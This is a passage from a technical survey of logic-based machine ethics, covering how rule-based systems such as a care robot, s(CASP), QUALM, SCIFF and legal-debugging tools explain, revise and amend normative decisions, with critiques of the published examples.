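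Pablo, however, can give only one answer, and so can a machine. The designer has to choose which theory decides. Before that, the designer has to choose the utilities, the alternatives and the facts that carry a moral judgement, such as who counts as a murderer. As with any weights, lesser wrongs can add up, and here two lesser harms outweigh a death. Taking a vote among the theories would not avoid the choice, because the result depends on how many versions of each theory the designers happened to write. In the table, four of the five verdicts favour the Madrid lie, but principialism and consequentialism have two votes each and deontologism has one.

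## Explaining a decision to the people it affects

People affected by a decision may ask why it was made. Suppose the care robot alerts the staff about a silent patient, and a nurse finds her napping. The patient might ask what led to the alert, why the robot did not leave her alone, or what would have prevented it from alerting the staff. Each question needs a different computation, and a correct answer to one may not help answer another.

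*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) groups explanations by the questions they answer. "What" and "why" questions are about what led to an outcome. "Why not" and "what if" questions are about a different outcome or different information. "How" questions are about how to change the system so that the same information produces a better result. The earliest expert systems, which gave advice based on rules, could only list the rules they had used, which gave users little idea of a system's goals or strategy. Čyras and colleagues therefore doubt that a system is explainable just because it is symbolic.

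### The care robot's answers

The version of the robot that judges each action by its worst possible result alerts the staff, because the patient has not answered and the robot has no evidence to rule out a collapse.

To explain what led to the alert, the system needs the chain of rules from the facts to the conclusion and a list of its assumptions. The solver has already found both, so the system only has to keep them. The answer might read: "You did not answer. You could have been asleep or you could have collapsed, and the robot had no evidence that ruled out a collapse. If you had collapsed, you would have been in danger, and a danger requires an alert." The answer must present the collapse as a possibility, because the nurse has already seen that it did not happen. It must also describe the evidence the robot had when it decided.

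This answer does not mention privacy, because the rule about privacy played no part in deriving the alert. To explain why the robot did not leave the patient alone, the system must also work out the alternative. It rules out the alert, solves the problem again and compares the results. If there is no solution, a hard constraint excludes the alternative, and the system can name that constraint. If there is a solution but it ranks lower, the system lists the breaches in each solution and finds the part of the ranking that places the alert higher. For the care robot, the explanation is: "The robot sent the alert despite the norm protecting your privacy, because it could not rule out that you were in danger, and the ranking treats an unanswered danger as worse than a breach of privacy."

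Even this sentence is incomplete, because the ranking alone did not determine the decision. A robot with the same ranking of the two breaches might have stayed quiet if it minimised expected loss. The system should add that it judges each action by its worst possible result, and it could also explain why. Engesser and Ciabattoni argue that assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and that averaging would be unjustified because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

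Sometimes the two solutions tie. If Sartre's young man joins the Resistance and his mother asks why he did not stay, the answer is that nothing in the norms or the ranking favoured joining. The solver may have returned the solution it found first. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, discuss a similar case, in which the small beans from a bag are black and the wrinkled ones are green. For a bean that is both small and wrinkled, their approach gives two predictions, each with its own explanation, and they suggest that human experts could resolve such dilemmas. When solutions tie, a system that explains only the one it chose makes an arbitrary choice look reasoned, so it has to check for other equally good solutions before it explains its decision.

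The patient might also ask about something the program does not contain, such as knocking again. The only correct answer is that knocking again was not among the robot's options. This won't satisfy her, but the designer can learn from it what to add.

Finding out what would have changed the result takes the most work. The system changes an input, repeats the whole decision, and looks for the smallest changes that lead to a different action. QUALM's counterfactual test also changes one thing and works out the consequences, but it does not choose an action again. With 30 true-or-false facts, there are 30 single changes to try and 435 pairs. The care robot might answer, "The robot would have left you alone if you had answered, if a sensor had shown that you were safely in bed, or if the ranking had treated a breach of privacy as worse than an unanswered danger." Which part is useful depends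 on who is asking, because the patient can agree to a sensor but only whoever sets the ranking can change it.

The first part of that answer reveals a mistake in the program. One of the robot's rules is "no_answer if collapsed", without exceptions, so any answer rules out a collapse. If the patient had called out that she had fallen and could not get up, the robot would have left her on the floor. The explanation accurately describes what the program would do, but the rule itself is wrong. The derivation of the alert doesn't reveal the mistake, because every step in it is valid. A reader is more likely to notice it after being told that the robot would have ignored a patient who answered.

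### From a proof to readable text

Few patients or nurses can read a formal derivation. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) show how the s(CASP) solver can turn its proofs into English. Most ASP solvers first replace every variable with all its possible values and then compute complete answer sets, which makes it hard to trace a conclusion back to the original rules. s(CASP) instead starts from the query and searches for rules whose conclusion matches it, then for rules that establish their conditions, and so on. The successful path forms a justification tree, which contains only the statements needed to support the query and to show that the program's constraints hold.

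To translate the tree, s(CASP) replaces the "if" of each rule with "because" and joins its conditions with "and". A condition "not p" becomes "there is no evidence that p holds", while the stronger "-p" becomes "it is not the case that p holds". For a pair of rules such as "p if not q" and "q if not p", the solver can choose either statement, and the text introduces its choice with "it is assumed that". A programmer can also supply a sentence for each statement. For a one-rule version of the care robot,

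```
alert if silent and not collapse_excluded.
```

the result could be "the robot alerts the staff, because the patient is silent, and there is no evidence that a collapse is impossible".

The standard wording for "not p", "there is no evidence that p", is clumsy but accurate, since the condition may hold only because a record is missing. A programmer's own wording can lose this qualification. In one of Arias and colleagues' examples, Bob goes to the opera on any day when there is no evidence that he stays at home. Their customised text reads "Bob does not stay at home", which turns a lack of evidence into a denial. The change is harmless here, but it would be dangerous to replace "there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant" with "the patient is not pregnant".

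The solver also has to explain why something is false, so the compiler generates extra rules for the ways each statement can fail. In another example, Peter is a short-sighted student without rich parents. A short-sighted patient gets laser surgery if he is not short of money and is not getting a corrective lens. He gets a corrective lens if he is not getting laser surgery. The program recommends a lens implant for Peter. It could justify ruling out surgery either because Peter is short of money or because he is getting a lens. The solver reports only the first, which saves time and keeps the text short.

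This justification happens to be the more useful one for Peter. If he had money, the program would have two stable models, one with surgery and one with a lens, so surgery would be an option. If the solver had reported only the lens, he would have learned that he is not getting surgery because he is getting something else. Both justifications are correct proofs, so a solver that stops at the first one it finds is not guaranteed to return the more useful one.

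Arias and colleagues also tested the method on a program that contains about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. They asked whether it would choose ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs, for a particular patient. The explanation bases the recommendation on the stage of the disease and a measurement of 0.35 for how much blood the heart pumps out. It also includes the lack of evidence of pregnancy or of a history of angioedema, a kind of swelling, either of which would make the drug dangerous. A doctor can check both points. The explanation also lists incompatible treatments that the program discarded.

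The program has 1,024 answer sets for this query, because treatments unrelated to it can be either chosen or left out. The s(CASP) solver needed only one partial model and took 0.35 seconds. Another tool, xclingo, took 1 minute and 53 seconds to justify the selected and discarded treatments, and it did not explain the negated conditions. Producing the explanation made s(CASP) at most 15% slower. These figures come from one query to one program, but they suggest that a system that has already found a proof can explain it in little extra time.

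Long proofs still need trimming, so the solver can show a proof at three lengths. The short version contains only the statements the programmer has picked, the middle version contains every statement the programmer defined, and the full version adds all the auxiliary steps. Anyone looking for missing records needs a separate option that adds conditions of the form "not p" to the two shorter versions.

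Selection can also hide a norm. The heart-failure text ends with the remark that the constraints hold because constraint number 1 holds. Norms are constraints in Gupta and colleagues' encoding, so a similar text could identify the norm that decided a case only by number. A justification tree contains only the proof that succeeded, so the system has to add a comparison separately to explain why one action ranked above another.

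### Objections and replies

Argumentation makes the comparison part of the explanation. An argument supports a claim, and other arguments may attack it. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of them. An explanation can then include an objection to the decision and why the objection fails.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies this to a robot that assists an elderly person. Its actions include reminding her to take her medicine, warning her that it will notify an overseer, and notifying the overseer. A decision tree scores each action on seven duties, such as respecting her autonomy and preventing harm. To compare two actions, the robot uses a principle learned from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. The principle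 has several clauses, each of which sets a minimum score difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if their score differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. The robot sorts its actions by this test and performs the best one.

The robot can choose an action this way but cannot explain its choice, because its reasons are implicit in the tree, the scores and the clauses. Liao and colleagues therefore translate them into arguments. An argument for an action assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable, and another argument attacks it by supporting the contrary of that assumption. The accepted arguments correspond to the actions the robot would choose. If the patient asks why the robot notified the overseer instead of reminding her again, the system can present the argument for another reminder and the argument that defeats it.

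The defeat ultimately depends on the minimum differences in the learned principle, which are only numbers. A patient who is told that the difference in harm prevention was large enough may reasonably ask why that amount was enough. The best available answer is probably to show her the cases from which that clause was learned, with the ethicists' judgements on them. She would then at least know whose judgement the robot was following.

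In *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024) start from explicit norms in a fixed order of importance. They adapt Kowalski and Satoh's definition, so that an action is obligatory if every best selection of norms consistent with the facts requires it. Their example has three norms, from least to most important: drivers should generally not overtake, they should overtake a car that appears obstructed, and they should not overtake a car in a danger zone. If a car appears obstructed and is in a danger zone, the third norm pre-empts the second, and overtaking is forbidden.

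To explain this, the method considers every subset of the facts and works out the verdict from that subset alone:

| Facts considered | Verdict |
|---|---|
| none | do not overtake |
| danger zone | do not overtake |
| obstructed | overtake |
| obstructed and danger zone | do not overtake |

Each row is an argument. One argument attacks another if it adds facts and reaches a different verdict, unless some of the added facts would already be enough for the new verdict. The argument from the obstruction attacks the argument from no facts, and the argument from both facts attacks the argument from the obstruction. In words, drivers should generally not overtake, but this car appears obstructed, so the driver should overtake it. However, the car is also in a danger zone, so the driver should not overtake it after all. The care robot's decision has the same form. The patient asked for privacy,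 so the robot should not alert the staff, but she is silent, so it should alert them.

The objections follow the order in which facts are added, not the order in which the driver noticed them, so the explanation reconstructs the decision rather than recording its history. The method also needs at least one argument for every subset of the facts, so 20 facts require over a million arguments, although the final explanation may contain only a few.

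Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that every obligation or prohibition has such an explanation if the ranking compares norms level by level and every largest consistent set of norms and facts settles the question. But an explanation can also exist for a duty that does not. For example, if the norms about obstructed cars and danger zones are equally important and both apply, overtaking is neither obligatory nor forbidden, yet the method produces one explanation for why it is obligatory and another for why it is forbidden. A system could therefore give a driver a persuasive reason for a nonexistent duty, so it should establish that a duty exists before explaining it.

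*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) addresses this gap for a different kind of argumentation. It studies the conditions under which a dialogue succeeds if and only if the underlying theory accepts the conclusion, so that a successful dialogue also proves that the theory accepts it.

Explaining why something is not obligatory is harder. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues leave this problem open, since an obligation may be absent either because the norms deliberately permit a choice or because they conflict. The difference matters to the mother of Sartre's young man, who may accept that her son had a conflicting duty but would be wrong to conclude that he was simply free to leave.

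Kakas and Michael point out that arguments can also provide reasons to prefer one abductive explanation of an observation over another. If the care robot heard a thud before the silence, a full account of its decision would include the argument that the patient was asleep and the thud as the reason for rejecting it. Without this, the patient might learn how the robot dealt with a collapse but not why it believed there had been one.

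### Explanations in deontic logic

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) combines arguments with a logic of obligation. It defines an explanation as the norms and deciding principles behind the accepted argument and behind an argument that defends it, together with the order of priority among those principles. The user sees these without the rest of the proof and can request further details from the system.

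Under this definition, however, the set need not include the norms of the defeated argument. The patient might learn that the norm about danger prevailed and which principle supported it, but not that it prevailed over her privacy. The people who most want an explanation are often those whose norm was defeated, so the basic answer should include that norm.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) translates a language model's explanations into formal logic so that a computer can check them. In one example, a deontic logic represents a reason to give a treatment and a reason against it as conditional norms. A further fact is supposed to cancel the reason against treatment, but the logic was not designed for one reason cancelling another. The language model instead restates the step as a preference, so that the reason for treatment takes precedence when the fact holds. This preference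 then becomes an obligation to give the treatment if the fact holds, and the logic derives that the treatment ought to be given.

The proof is valid, but the ranking is no longer visible because it is encoded as an ordinary norm. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from that norm, but not that any hospital or legislature ever adopted it. A reader of the explanation would need to know which norms came from the rulebook and which the language model added to complete the argument.

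### Evidence from users

A correct explanation may still fail to help the person who reads it. Arias and colleagues measured running times, and Fungwacharakorn and colleagues proved theorems, but neither group tested its explanations on people. Kakas and Michael cite many psychological experiments to support the view that human reasoning is largely argumentative. These experiments give some reason to expect that people can follow objections and replies, but they do not measure how well people understand a machine's decision.

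Liao and colleagues cite an earlier empirical study of how different types of explanation affect users. It compared traces, which list the rules a system used, with justifications and with accounts of the system's strategy. Justifications were the most effective at changing users' attitudes towards the system. In the sense Čyras and colleagues report, a justification gives the rationale behind each step. The justification trees of s(CASP) are closer to traces, despite their name. They can show that danger requires an alert, but they show why anyone adopted that rule only if the programmer adds the reason to the text.

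A change in attitude is also a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A patient who comes to trust the care robot is worse off if it would leave her on the floor when she calls for help. In a better experiment, researchers would give people explanations of sound and faulty decisions and count how many faults they find. Researchers could also ask them to predict what the robot would do if one fact were different, which would show whether they understood the rule or only found the text convincing.

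## Revising a decision when facts or duties change

A decision that was right when a system made it may need changing an hour later. When a new fact arrives, such as a nurse's report that the care robot's patient is only asleep, the system only has to work out its conclusions again. When a duty lapses, as the duty to leave the patient alone does if she withdraws her request for privacy, the system also needs a record of why nobody performed it. Amending a rule, such as the hospital's rule on alerts for every patient, is the riskiest change because it may alter verdicts in cases that nobody had in mind.

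### New facts and old conclusions

In the lending example, Ann could borrow until somebody added the fact that the library had suspended her. If a clerk deletes that fact when the suspension ends, nobody can reconstruct why the library refused to lend to her last month.

Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid deletion in EVOLP/R, the part of QUALM that handles updates. It builds on EVOLP, a language that José Alferes and colleagues introduced in 2002 for logic programs that change over time. Every statement that can change has a complement, which means that the statement is false. To record a change, the system adds the statement or its complement with a date, and the later entry overrides the earlier one. Suppose Ann is a member from day 1, the library suspends her on day 10, and it lifts the suspension on day 30:

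| Day the question is about | Latest entry on the suspension | May Ann borrow? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | yes |
| 20 | suspended (day 10) | no |
| 40 | not suspended (day 30) | yes |

EVOLP/R keeps new entries pending until somebody asks a question. It then activates the entries up to the date of the question and revises the stored conclusions that depend on them. This saves work, but a robot that makes a decision and acts on it for ten minutes without asking another question would ignore anything it learned in that time.

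An entry sometimes needs two dates, one for when a fact became true and one for when the system learned of it. Suppose that on day 20 a clerk enters a suspension that began on day 10. If the entry has only day 10, a loan the library made on day 15 now looks like a mistake. If it has only day 20, the record is wrong about when the suspension began. Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, describe agents that store both dates (KGP stands for knowledge, goals and plan). One of their agents records having observed at time 12 that another agent issued a parking fine at time 10. With both dates, a reviewer can distinguish what was true on day 15 from what the library knew that day.

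### The trolley in the fog

That distinction matters most when an agent has to answer for a decision it would not make today. Pereira and Saptawijaya give an example based on the Loop case. The side track loops back towards the five people, but there is fog, and the agent sees only a part of the track that looks straight. In simplified form, the program is:

```
hit(X) if divert and on_side_track(X).
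save if straight and divert.
save if loop and hit(X) and heavy(X).
straight if foggy.
loop if not foggy.
foggy.   on_side_track(man).   heavy(man).
```

The agent diverts the trolley, which kills the man. QUALM then tests the counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved". This is false in the fog case, because the second rule still makes "save" true when the computer blocks the collision. The death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect permits the diversion.

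When the fog lifts, the system adds the complement of "foggy". The program now yields "loop" instead of "straight", so the five survive only if something heavy stops the trolley. The same counterfactual is now true, so double effect forbids the diversion.

The agent can defend its decision with a compound counterfactual (one counterfactual nested inside another) of the form "Had I known then what I know now, acting differently would have led to something better". If this is false, better information would not have helped. To evaluate it, QUALM keeps today's knowledge, intervenes on the past action and works out what follows. Because entries are dated, it can do this without first undoing everything it has learned since. Here the claim is "Had I known that the track loops, then not diverting the trolley would have saved the five", which is false because nothing else would have stopped the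 trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that not diverting it would have been no better morally, and that the diversion was permissible given what the agent knew.

The second half of this defence is stronger than the first. The inner counterfactual is only about the five. It would have been true of the man on the side track, because he would have lived. Under double effect, an agent with today's knowledge would have had to leave the trolley alone and let the five die. The defence therefore applies double effect to the original decision but a different test, whether the five survive, to the alternative, and the man's family could fairly ask why the standard changed.

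The program also does not distinguish the track's actual shape from the agent's belief about it. Fog hides the track's shape without changing it, and if the fog had lifted to reveal a straight track, these rules would still imply that it loops. Icard and colleagues store Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts. Doing the same here would let the program record that the track looped all along and that the agent believed otherwise.

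### The man in the cart

Pereira and Saptawijaya then have the agent realise, as the trolley approaches, that the man on the side track is too light to stop it. The agent can push a heavy cart off a bridge over the track. The program gains two rules, one that puts a pushed object on the track and one that puts anything inside the object there too. Abduction now finds a plan to divert the trolley and push the cart. Afterwards the agent learns that a heavy man was inside the cart. Once the system adds this fact, it follows that the trolley hit him.

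According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, the man's death was instrumental in saving the five, so the agent has to appeal to triple effect. Two results support that appeal. If nobody had pushed the cart, the trolley would not have hit the man. Pushing the man himself cannot explain the collision, because he was not standing on the bridge. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that his death was a side effect of pushing the cart.

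Under the published rules, however, the agent does not need triple effect. The program contains the fact that the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the computer blocks only the collision with the man, the cart still stops the trolley and the five survive. The counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved" is then false, and double effect alone permits the plan. The man's death counts as a means, and the published verdict follows, only if the intervention also blocks the collision with the cart.

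Neither test takes into account that the agent did not know about the man, which seems to be the most important fact. An agent who had watched him climb into the cart would get the same verdicts. A programmer could distinguish the two cases by adding a rule that compares the dates in the record, since the push came before the agent learned that the man was inside.

### Expectations about events

Duties change too, and to follow them a system has to compare what should happen with what does happen. SCIFF is an abductive proof procedure for this task. It came out of a European research project on societies of software agents, and it checks agents from the outside, using only events that others can observe. Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, translate norms into expectations, which are abduced statements that an event should or should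 not happen:

| Norm | Expectation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A is obligatory | E(A) | A should happen |
| A is forbidden | EN(A) | A should not happen |
| A is permitted | ¬EN(A) | there is no expectation that A will not happen |
| omitting A is permitted | ¬E(A) | there is no expectation that A will happen |

A separate statement, H(A), records that A has happened. The norms themselves are integrity constraints that lead from events to expectations. One of Alberti and colleagues' examples requires a buyer to answer every offer by a deadline. With a deadline of ten units of time, it reads:

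```
if H(offer, T1)
then E(accept, T2) and T2 ≤ T1 + 10
  or E(refuse, T2) and T2 ≤ T1 + 10.
```

Suppose an offer arrives at time 5. SCIFF abduces an expectation that the buyer will accept by time 15, and keeps a refusal by time 15 as an alternative. A refusal recorded at time 12 matches the second expectation and fulfils the norm. If there is no answer, the expectations stay pending until the record closes to new events, and SCIFF then reports a violation. A prohibition is violated by a single matching event and fulfilled only if the record closes without one.

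Kowalski and Satoh's system uses abduction to assume the actions that satisfy a goal, whereas SCIFF assumes only the expectation and waits for the event. Alberti and colleagues note that a designer could add the constraint "if E(A) then H(A)", and the system would then bring about whatever the norms require. That might suit a machine that controls its own actions, but a monitor with this constraint would find that everybody had complied. SCIFF therefore only checks whether events match expectations.

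A set of expectations is also unacceptable if it contains both E(A) and EN(A), or any expectation together with its negation. SCIFF therefore finds no solution when an agent has two conflicting duties, as under axiom D.

### A duty that lapses and returns

In the original SCIFF, the only way to satisfy an obligation was to perform it. But if a court sets a contract aside, nobody has to carry it out any more. *Dischargeable Obligations in the SCIFF framework* (Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2020) adds a statement D(E(A)), which means that the obligation to do A has been discharged. The original obligation, E(A), stays in the record, but failing to do A no longer counts as a violation.

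Their main example is Article 96 of the Japanese Civil Code. It allows people to rescind a declaration of intention that they made because of fraud or duress. Bob tampers with the mileage of a car, and this induces Alice to declare that she will buy it. A mechanic then installs a gas-fuel system in the car for her. Alice finds out about the fraud and rescinds. The system reasons as follows:

1. Alice's declaration creates an expectation that she will buy the car.
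2. Bob's fraud induced the declaration, so she has permission to rescind it.
3. She rescinds, and because she had permission, the contract becomes void.
4. Since the contract is void, the expectation that she will buy the car is discharged.

Alice has to pay the mechanic's bill unless she rescinds the purchase and asserts the rescission against him. Article 96 forbids her to assert it against a third party who did not know of the fraud, so she still owes the money. If the record also shows that the mechanic knew about the mileage, the prohibition no longer applies, and she owes him nothing once she asserts the rescission against him.

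A discharge is an assumption that satisfies an obligation, as performance does. Without a further restriction, the solver could cancel Alice's debt to the mechanic simply by assuming a discharge, just as the care robot could assume that its patient was asleep. Alberti and colleagues prevent this by accepting only answers with a minimal set of discharges, so every discharge must come from a rule whose conditions hold.

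Sometimes the reason for a discharge turns out to be invalid. In a second example, Alice agrees to buy a piece of land from Bob after Clyde threatens her. She later rescinds because of the threat, which discharges her obligation to pay and Bob's obligation to sell. Then it emerges that Bob had received a higher offer and had threatened Alice to make her rescind. Her rescission is therefore void, and both obligations return.

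The system cannot bring back an obligation by adding E(pay) again, because E(pay) never left the record and the discharge would still apply to it. It adds a statement about the discharge instead:

| Event | Entry added | Must Alice pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice agrees to buy | E(pay) | yes |
| She rescinds | D(E(pay)) | no |
| Her rescission proves void | E(D(E(pay))) | yes |

The system can add any number of layers. If a further discovery showed that the rescission was valid after all, the system would add D(E(D(E(pay)))), and Alice would again not have to pay. A reader can follow the whole dispute by reading the entries from the inside out.

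The example's list of events omits Bob's knowledge of Clyde's threat. Clyde is a third party, and Article 96 allows rescission for a third party's threat only if the other party to the contract knew of it. Without that event, the rules do not permit Alice to rescind, so there is no discharge and nothing to reinstate.

A more general weakness is that discharges have no dates of their own. Suppose Alice had to pay by day 10, rescinded on day 5, and learned on day 20 that her rescission was void. The reinstated obligation keeps its original deadline, so it is already ten days overdue when it returns, and no payment can fulfil it. A programmer who wants to treat her fairly has to write a rule that sets a new deadline.

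An obligation can also lapse while the contract stands. Under Article 130, if a party intentionally prevents a condition from being fulfilled because its fulfilment would harm them, the other party may treat the condition as fulfilled. In Alberti and colleagues' example, Alice orders a computer from Bob, then learns that she has an immune disorder and must not meet strangers, so she locks her door. The system discharges Bob's obligation to deliver. This protects Bob from a charge of breach, but it does not fully implement the article. If the delivery counted as fulfilled, Bob might be entitled to payment, but a discharge does not record a delivery and so cannot trigger a rule about payment.

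Alberti and colleagues prove that the extended procedure is sound if each rule that discharges an obligation has no other conclusion. They also recommend that a rule discharge only an obligation that appears among its own conditions. Without this restriction, the solver has to try every pairing of an obligation with a discharge. In their tests, the solver found one solution within three seconds for 100 obligations and 100 discharges, but it took almost three hours to find all solutions for eight of each.

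The framework has no priorities between obligations and does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Alberti and colleagues suggest that a designer could turn off the check for violations and let a breach discharge the broken duty and create the next-best one. Jones's failure to go would then discharge his duty to help. But that duty would look the same in the record as one a court had set aside, so the designer would still need something like a sanction atom to show that Jones did wrong.

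### Amending a rule

When a legislature or a hospital changes a rule, the old version still matters for decisions that people made under it. Pereira and Saptawijaya handle this by giving each rule a name and adding the name as a condition. In the library example, a rule that librarians are absent during renovations becomes:

```
absent if renovation and in_force(renovation_rule).
```

The entry in_force(renovation_rule) switches the rule on from its date, and its complement switches the rule off. To amend a rule, a programmer switches off the old version and switches on the new one on the same day. The system can then judge an earlier decision by the rules in force at the time. QUALM used the same method to keep the two rules about pushing objects off the bridge switched off until the agent needed them.

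EVOLP also allows a program to add new rules as it runs, with newer rules overriding older ones when they conflict. This makes repeals easy, but it can also cancel exceptions that were meant to stand. Suppose a hospital has long allowed parents to stay overnight with their children, and today it issues a general rule that visitors must leave at eight. If the newer rule always prevails, the parents have to go home, although whoever wrote the new rule probably meant to keep the exception. Somebody has to decide for each amendment whether the newer or the more specific rule should take priority.

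### Finding the rule behind an unwanted verdict

People often discover that a rule needs amending only when it produces a verdict they cannot accept. Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, in *Legal Debugging in Propositional Legal Representation*, give an example from the Japanese Supreme Court. A tenant went home for a while and let his son use the rented room. The landlord cancelled the lease under a Civil Code provision that allows this when a tenant sublets without approval. Read literally, the provision supported the landlord, but the court held that it did not apply because the arrangement had not harmed the trust between him and the tenant.

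Fungwacharakorn and Satoh's method helps a judge find the source of such a verdict by borrowing a technique for locating errors in software. The judge starts from the unwanted conclusion, that the cancellation is valid, and checks each statement it depends on: whether the lease should count as effective, whether the son's stay should count as a sublease, and whether the landlord should count as having approved it. If the judge disagrees with the program on one of these, the search continues from that statement. Here the judge agrees with the program that there was a lease and a sublease but no approval, so the fault must lie in the rules for cancellation itself. The method's term for the conclusion that the cancellation is valid is the "culprit".

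The search always ends because the method assumes that no legal rule depends on itself. The method also treats the facts of the case as settled, so a judge cannot avoid an unwanted verdict by denying that the son used the room.

Once the culprit is found, it still has to be repaired. Fungwacharakorn and Satoh suggest an exception for tenants who have not abused the landlord's trust, but the program contained nothing about trust, so a person had to supply the idea. *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024) notes that adding such exceptions to PROLEG, a system for reasoning about Japanese law, takes much time and legal expertise.

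Language models may be able to suggest which details of a case call for an exception. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (2026), asked four models to compare descriptions of traffic cases with logical formulas. One task was to notice details more specific than the formula, such as the "vehicle" being a tractor. Three of the four models found at least 90% of these details, but 17% to 60% of the details the models flagged were wrong. The test covered only six cases, and no legal expert had checked the correct answers, so the results justify little more than a proper test of the idea.

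### When one repair changes other cases

The same unwanted verdict usually has several possible repairs. Suppose a simplified tenancy law has two rules:

```
may_cancel if sublet and not approved.
may_cancel if rent_unpaid.
```

To protect the tenant whose son used the room, a programmer could delete the first rule. Another repair is to add an exception to the conclusion, so that no landlord may cancel while trust is intact. In PROLEG, an exception of this kind applies to every rule with that conclusion. The programmer could also add the condition "not trust_intact" to the first rule only. Each repair gives the right verdict for the tenant, but they treat other people differently:

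| Case | Before the repair | Delete the first rule | Exception to the conclusion | Condition on the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son uses the room, trust intact | may cancel | may not | may not | may not |
| Stranger sublets, trust broken | may cancel | may not | may cancel | may cancel |
| Rent unpaid, trust intact | may cancel | may cancel | may not | may cancel |

Deleting the rule allows tenants to sublet to anyone. The general exception protects tenants who don't pay their rent if they are otherwise trustworthy. Only the condition on the first rule leaves both of the other verdicts unchanged. It still changes the verdict for a stranger who sublets without harming trust, but the court's reasoning covers that case too.

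Even this repair decides who has the burden of proof, although nobody had raised that question. With the condition "not trust_intact", the landlord may cancel if there is no evidence either way. With "trust_broken" instead, the landlord could cancel only with evidence of a breach of trust. Both versions give the same result for every case in the table. In Fungwacharakorn and Satoh's account of the ruling, the landlord has to prove that the tenant destroyed the trust between them, but the exception they suggest applies only if the facts show that the tenant did not abuse that trust.

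The number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of faults. If a rulebook has ten independent faults and each can be repaired in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, none of which changes more than necessary. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) therefore proposes narrowing the choice by asking the user questions. It deals with logics in which new facts never remove conclusions, but the idea also applies when they can. A system needs only two candidate repairs to find a useful question, which is a case where they give different results. Here it could ask whether a landlord may cancel when a trustworthy tenant has not paid the rent. A yes would rule out the general exception. A lawyer can answer that kind of question without reading any code, but the result depends on which cases the system compares.

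### After a false alarm

New facts or duties can change an agent's decision only if it has not yet acted. Sadri and colleagues describe an agent called John, who has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500. He then receives a parking fine of £150 and can't afford both. If his priorities favour social duties, he pays the fine and perhaps looks for a cheaper upgrade. Otherwise, he ignores the fine and buys the computer. Had the fine arrived after he bought the computer, he would have had £100 left and could not have paid it in full, whatever his priorities.

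The care robot is in a similar position when it learns that its patient was only asleep. Suppose it calls to her at 14:00, gets no answer, alerts the staff at 14:01 and unlocks her door at 14:03. It plans to phone a doctor at 14:06, but at 14:04 a nurse reports that the patient is napping.

The system adds "asleep" and the complement of "collapsed". If the robot had assumed a collapse, perhaps after hearing a thud, it withdraws that assumption, and if it had kept both explanations open, it removes the collapse from its list. Either way, danger no longer follows from the program, so the robot has no reason to phone the doctor and cancels the call. KGP agents store each planned action under the goal it serves, which makes it easy to find actions that are no longer needed.

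The robot cannot cancel the alert. In Sadri and colleagues' design, an action that the agent has carried out leaves the plan but stays in the agent's knowledge with its time. The robot needs this record when it repeats its abductive search. If "alert" were still an open assumption, the best solution would now be {asleep}, with no alert or privacy breach, as if the robot had left the patient alone. Because "alert" is recorded as a fact, the program still derives privacy_breach. The robot can lock the door again, but that is a new action and does not undo the intrusion.

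The robot's defence has to rest on what it knew at 14:01, when nothing in the record ruled out a collapse. The compound counterfactual does not help the robot in the way it helped the agent in the fog. "Had the robot known that she was asleep, leaving her alone would have been better" is true, but the same could be said of any false alarm.

The nurse may also be mistaken. If she returns at 14:10 and cannot wake the patient, the duty to phone the doctor applies again and needs a new deadline, like Alice's obligation to pay.

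## Planning within norms, and what the search costs

When the nurse reports that the patient is napping, the care robot must quickly work out its decision again. Its program has four possible assumptions, which form only 16 sets, few enough to list by hand. A program with 40 possible assumptions has about a trillion sets, so a computer needs a method that avoids examining most of them.

### Searching backwards from a goal

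An abductive proof procedure starts with the goal and replaces it, step by step, with whatever would make it true. *Integration of abductive reasoning and constraint optimization in SCIFF* (Gavanelli, Alberti and Lamma) describes how this works in SCIFF, the procedure that turned Alice's contract into expectations. At each point, SCIFF stores the goals it still has to prove, the assumptions it has made, and the integrity constraints those assumptions affect. Its unfolding step replaces a statement with the conditions of a rule that concludes it, and opens a separate branch for each such rule. Its propagation step compares the assumptions with the constraints and deletes any condition that the assumptions satisfy.

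For the care robot, which has to explain why its patient did not answer, the search would go like this:

1. Unfolding "no_answer" opens two branches, one for "asleep" and one for "collapsed".
2. The branch for "asleep" ends with the solution {asleep}, because nothing in it makes "danger" true.
3. In the branch for "collapsed", unfolding turns the constraint on danger into "if collapsed, then alert or unanswered_danger". Propagation deletes the condition.
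4. The rest of the constraint is a choice, so the branch splits and ends with {collapsed, alert} and {collapsed, unanswered_danger}.

These are the three minimal sets from the robot's table, and the computer found them without examining the other 13. It also checks constraints as it searches, so if a sensor had ruled out a collapse, the second branch would have ended before the computer considered any alert.

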